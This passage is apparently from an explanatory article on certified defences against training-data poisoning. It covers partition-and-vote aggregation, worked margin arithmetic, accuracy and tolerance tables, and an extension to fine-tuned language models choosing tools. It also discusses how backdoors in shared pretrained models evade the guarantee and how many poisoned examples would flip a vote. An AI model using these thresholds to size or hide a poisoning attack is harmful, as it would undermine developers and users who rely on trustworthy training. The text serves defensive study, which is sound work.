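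Real models do not follow this formula exactly. With about 50,000 poisoned lists, Gemma-3-4b-it began to learn the backdoor without clean data, which the formula does not predict. When Qwen3-8B had only 500 poisoned lists, adding more clean ones weakened the backdoor, so whether a clean list strengthens or weakens the backdoor can depend on the rest of the data.

An attacker could also plant the contrasting lists. They would then count as poison, even though an honest supplier might provide the same lists.

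### Outvoting poison instead of finding it

A developer can avoid both problems by limiting how much any small set of examples can change the model's answers. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each part, and takes the most common answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so adding or deleting one example does not move any others. Each addition or deletion therefore changes only one model, and at most one vote.

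Suppose the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. In the worst case, every poison is in a different part and switches that part's model from the winner to the runner-up. After r such changes, the winner has n₁ − r votes and the runner-up has n₂ + r. The winner stays ahead as long as

n₁ − r > n₂ + r, which means r < (n₁ − n₂)/2

For example, if 150 of 250 models answer "stop sign", 60 answer "speed limit" and 40 give other answers, the winning margin is 90. The vote tolerates 44 poisons, or 45 if "stop sign" wins ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it is the same as deleting one example and adding another, possibly in a different part.

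The developer can make this calculation without knowing whether the data are clean. If the training set contains at most 44 added poisons, the vote gives the same answer as it would without them, however well they are disguised and however they combine with other examples. The guarantee also covers inputs with a trigger, provided the trigger would not work on a model trained on clean data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023), so it would not protect against the tennis ball.

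This is the nearest thing to a breakdown point for a neural network's predictions, but it costs accuracy because each model sees so little data. In Levine and Feizi's results below, the last column gives the largest number of added or deleted examples for which at least half of the test pictures still have a guaranteed correct answer:

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
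|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

For comparison, the networks that Khaddaj and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10 were about 87% accurate, though their design was different. With k models, the highest possible tolerance is k/2, when they all agree, so adding models raises it. But with 250 models, each trains on only about 200 CIFAR-10 pictures and is 35% accurate, so the winning margins shrink. Nine poisons are also far fewer than the 50 or more in most of the image attacks that researchers have used to test attribution.

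If each model needs m examples, the vote can tolerate poisoning of at most 1/(2m) of the data. With one example per model, this limit would be one half, the same as the median's breakdown point. Levine and Feizi came close to that on the simple task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. They sorted the pictures into two groups without using any labels, then let each labelled picture vote on which group was which. The resulting classifier was 95.5% accurate and tolerated 5,952 wrong labels out of 13,007, or 45.8%. But the method assumes that nobody has altered the pictures, so it protects only against changed labels.

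*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by using each example to train several models. There may be little room for further improvement. If the hypothesis in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting with models that learn from as few examples as possible is within a constant factor of the best protection any method could offer.

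Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend the vote to language models. They point out that a developer may care less about small changes in wording than about a specific harmful answer, which is harder for an attacker to produce. In the traffic-sign example, 46 poisons could make "speed limit" win, but an answer that started with no votes would need 76.

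They fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to choose software tools, each on a separate set of 100 examples. For the typical request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to switch the copies' vote to a different valid tool call. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. That comparison does not measure how much accuracy the developer loses by dividing the data. Running the copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3.

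The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model would be in every copy. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned pretraining documents, a developer would need to pretrain at least 500 models separately. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, on about 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 500 models would give each one 520 million, enough for a model with only 26 million parameters by the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

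Voting can work much better in practice than its guarantee, because a single poisoned example seldom controls the model trained on it. Ghitu and Wicker manipulated 10% of a dataset of human preferences and trained 20 models on separate parts of it. This was far more poison than the guarantee covers, but voting lowered the attack's success rate from as much as 49% for a single model to less than 6% in every test.

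The vote also suppresses rare but legitimate information. If it prevents any 250 planted documents from changing an answer, it also prevents any 250 legitimate documents from changing it. Khaddaj and colleagues object that real models need features that occur in only a few examples. A fact that appears in five documents can be in the training data of at most five of 500 models, and the other 495 will probably outvote them.
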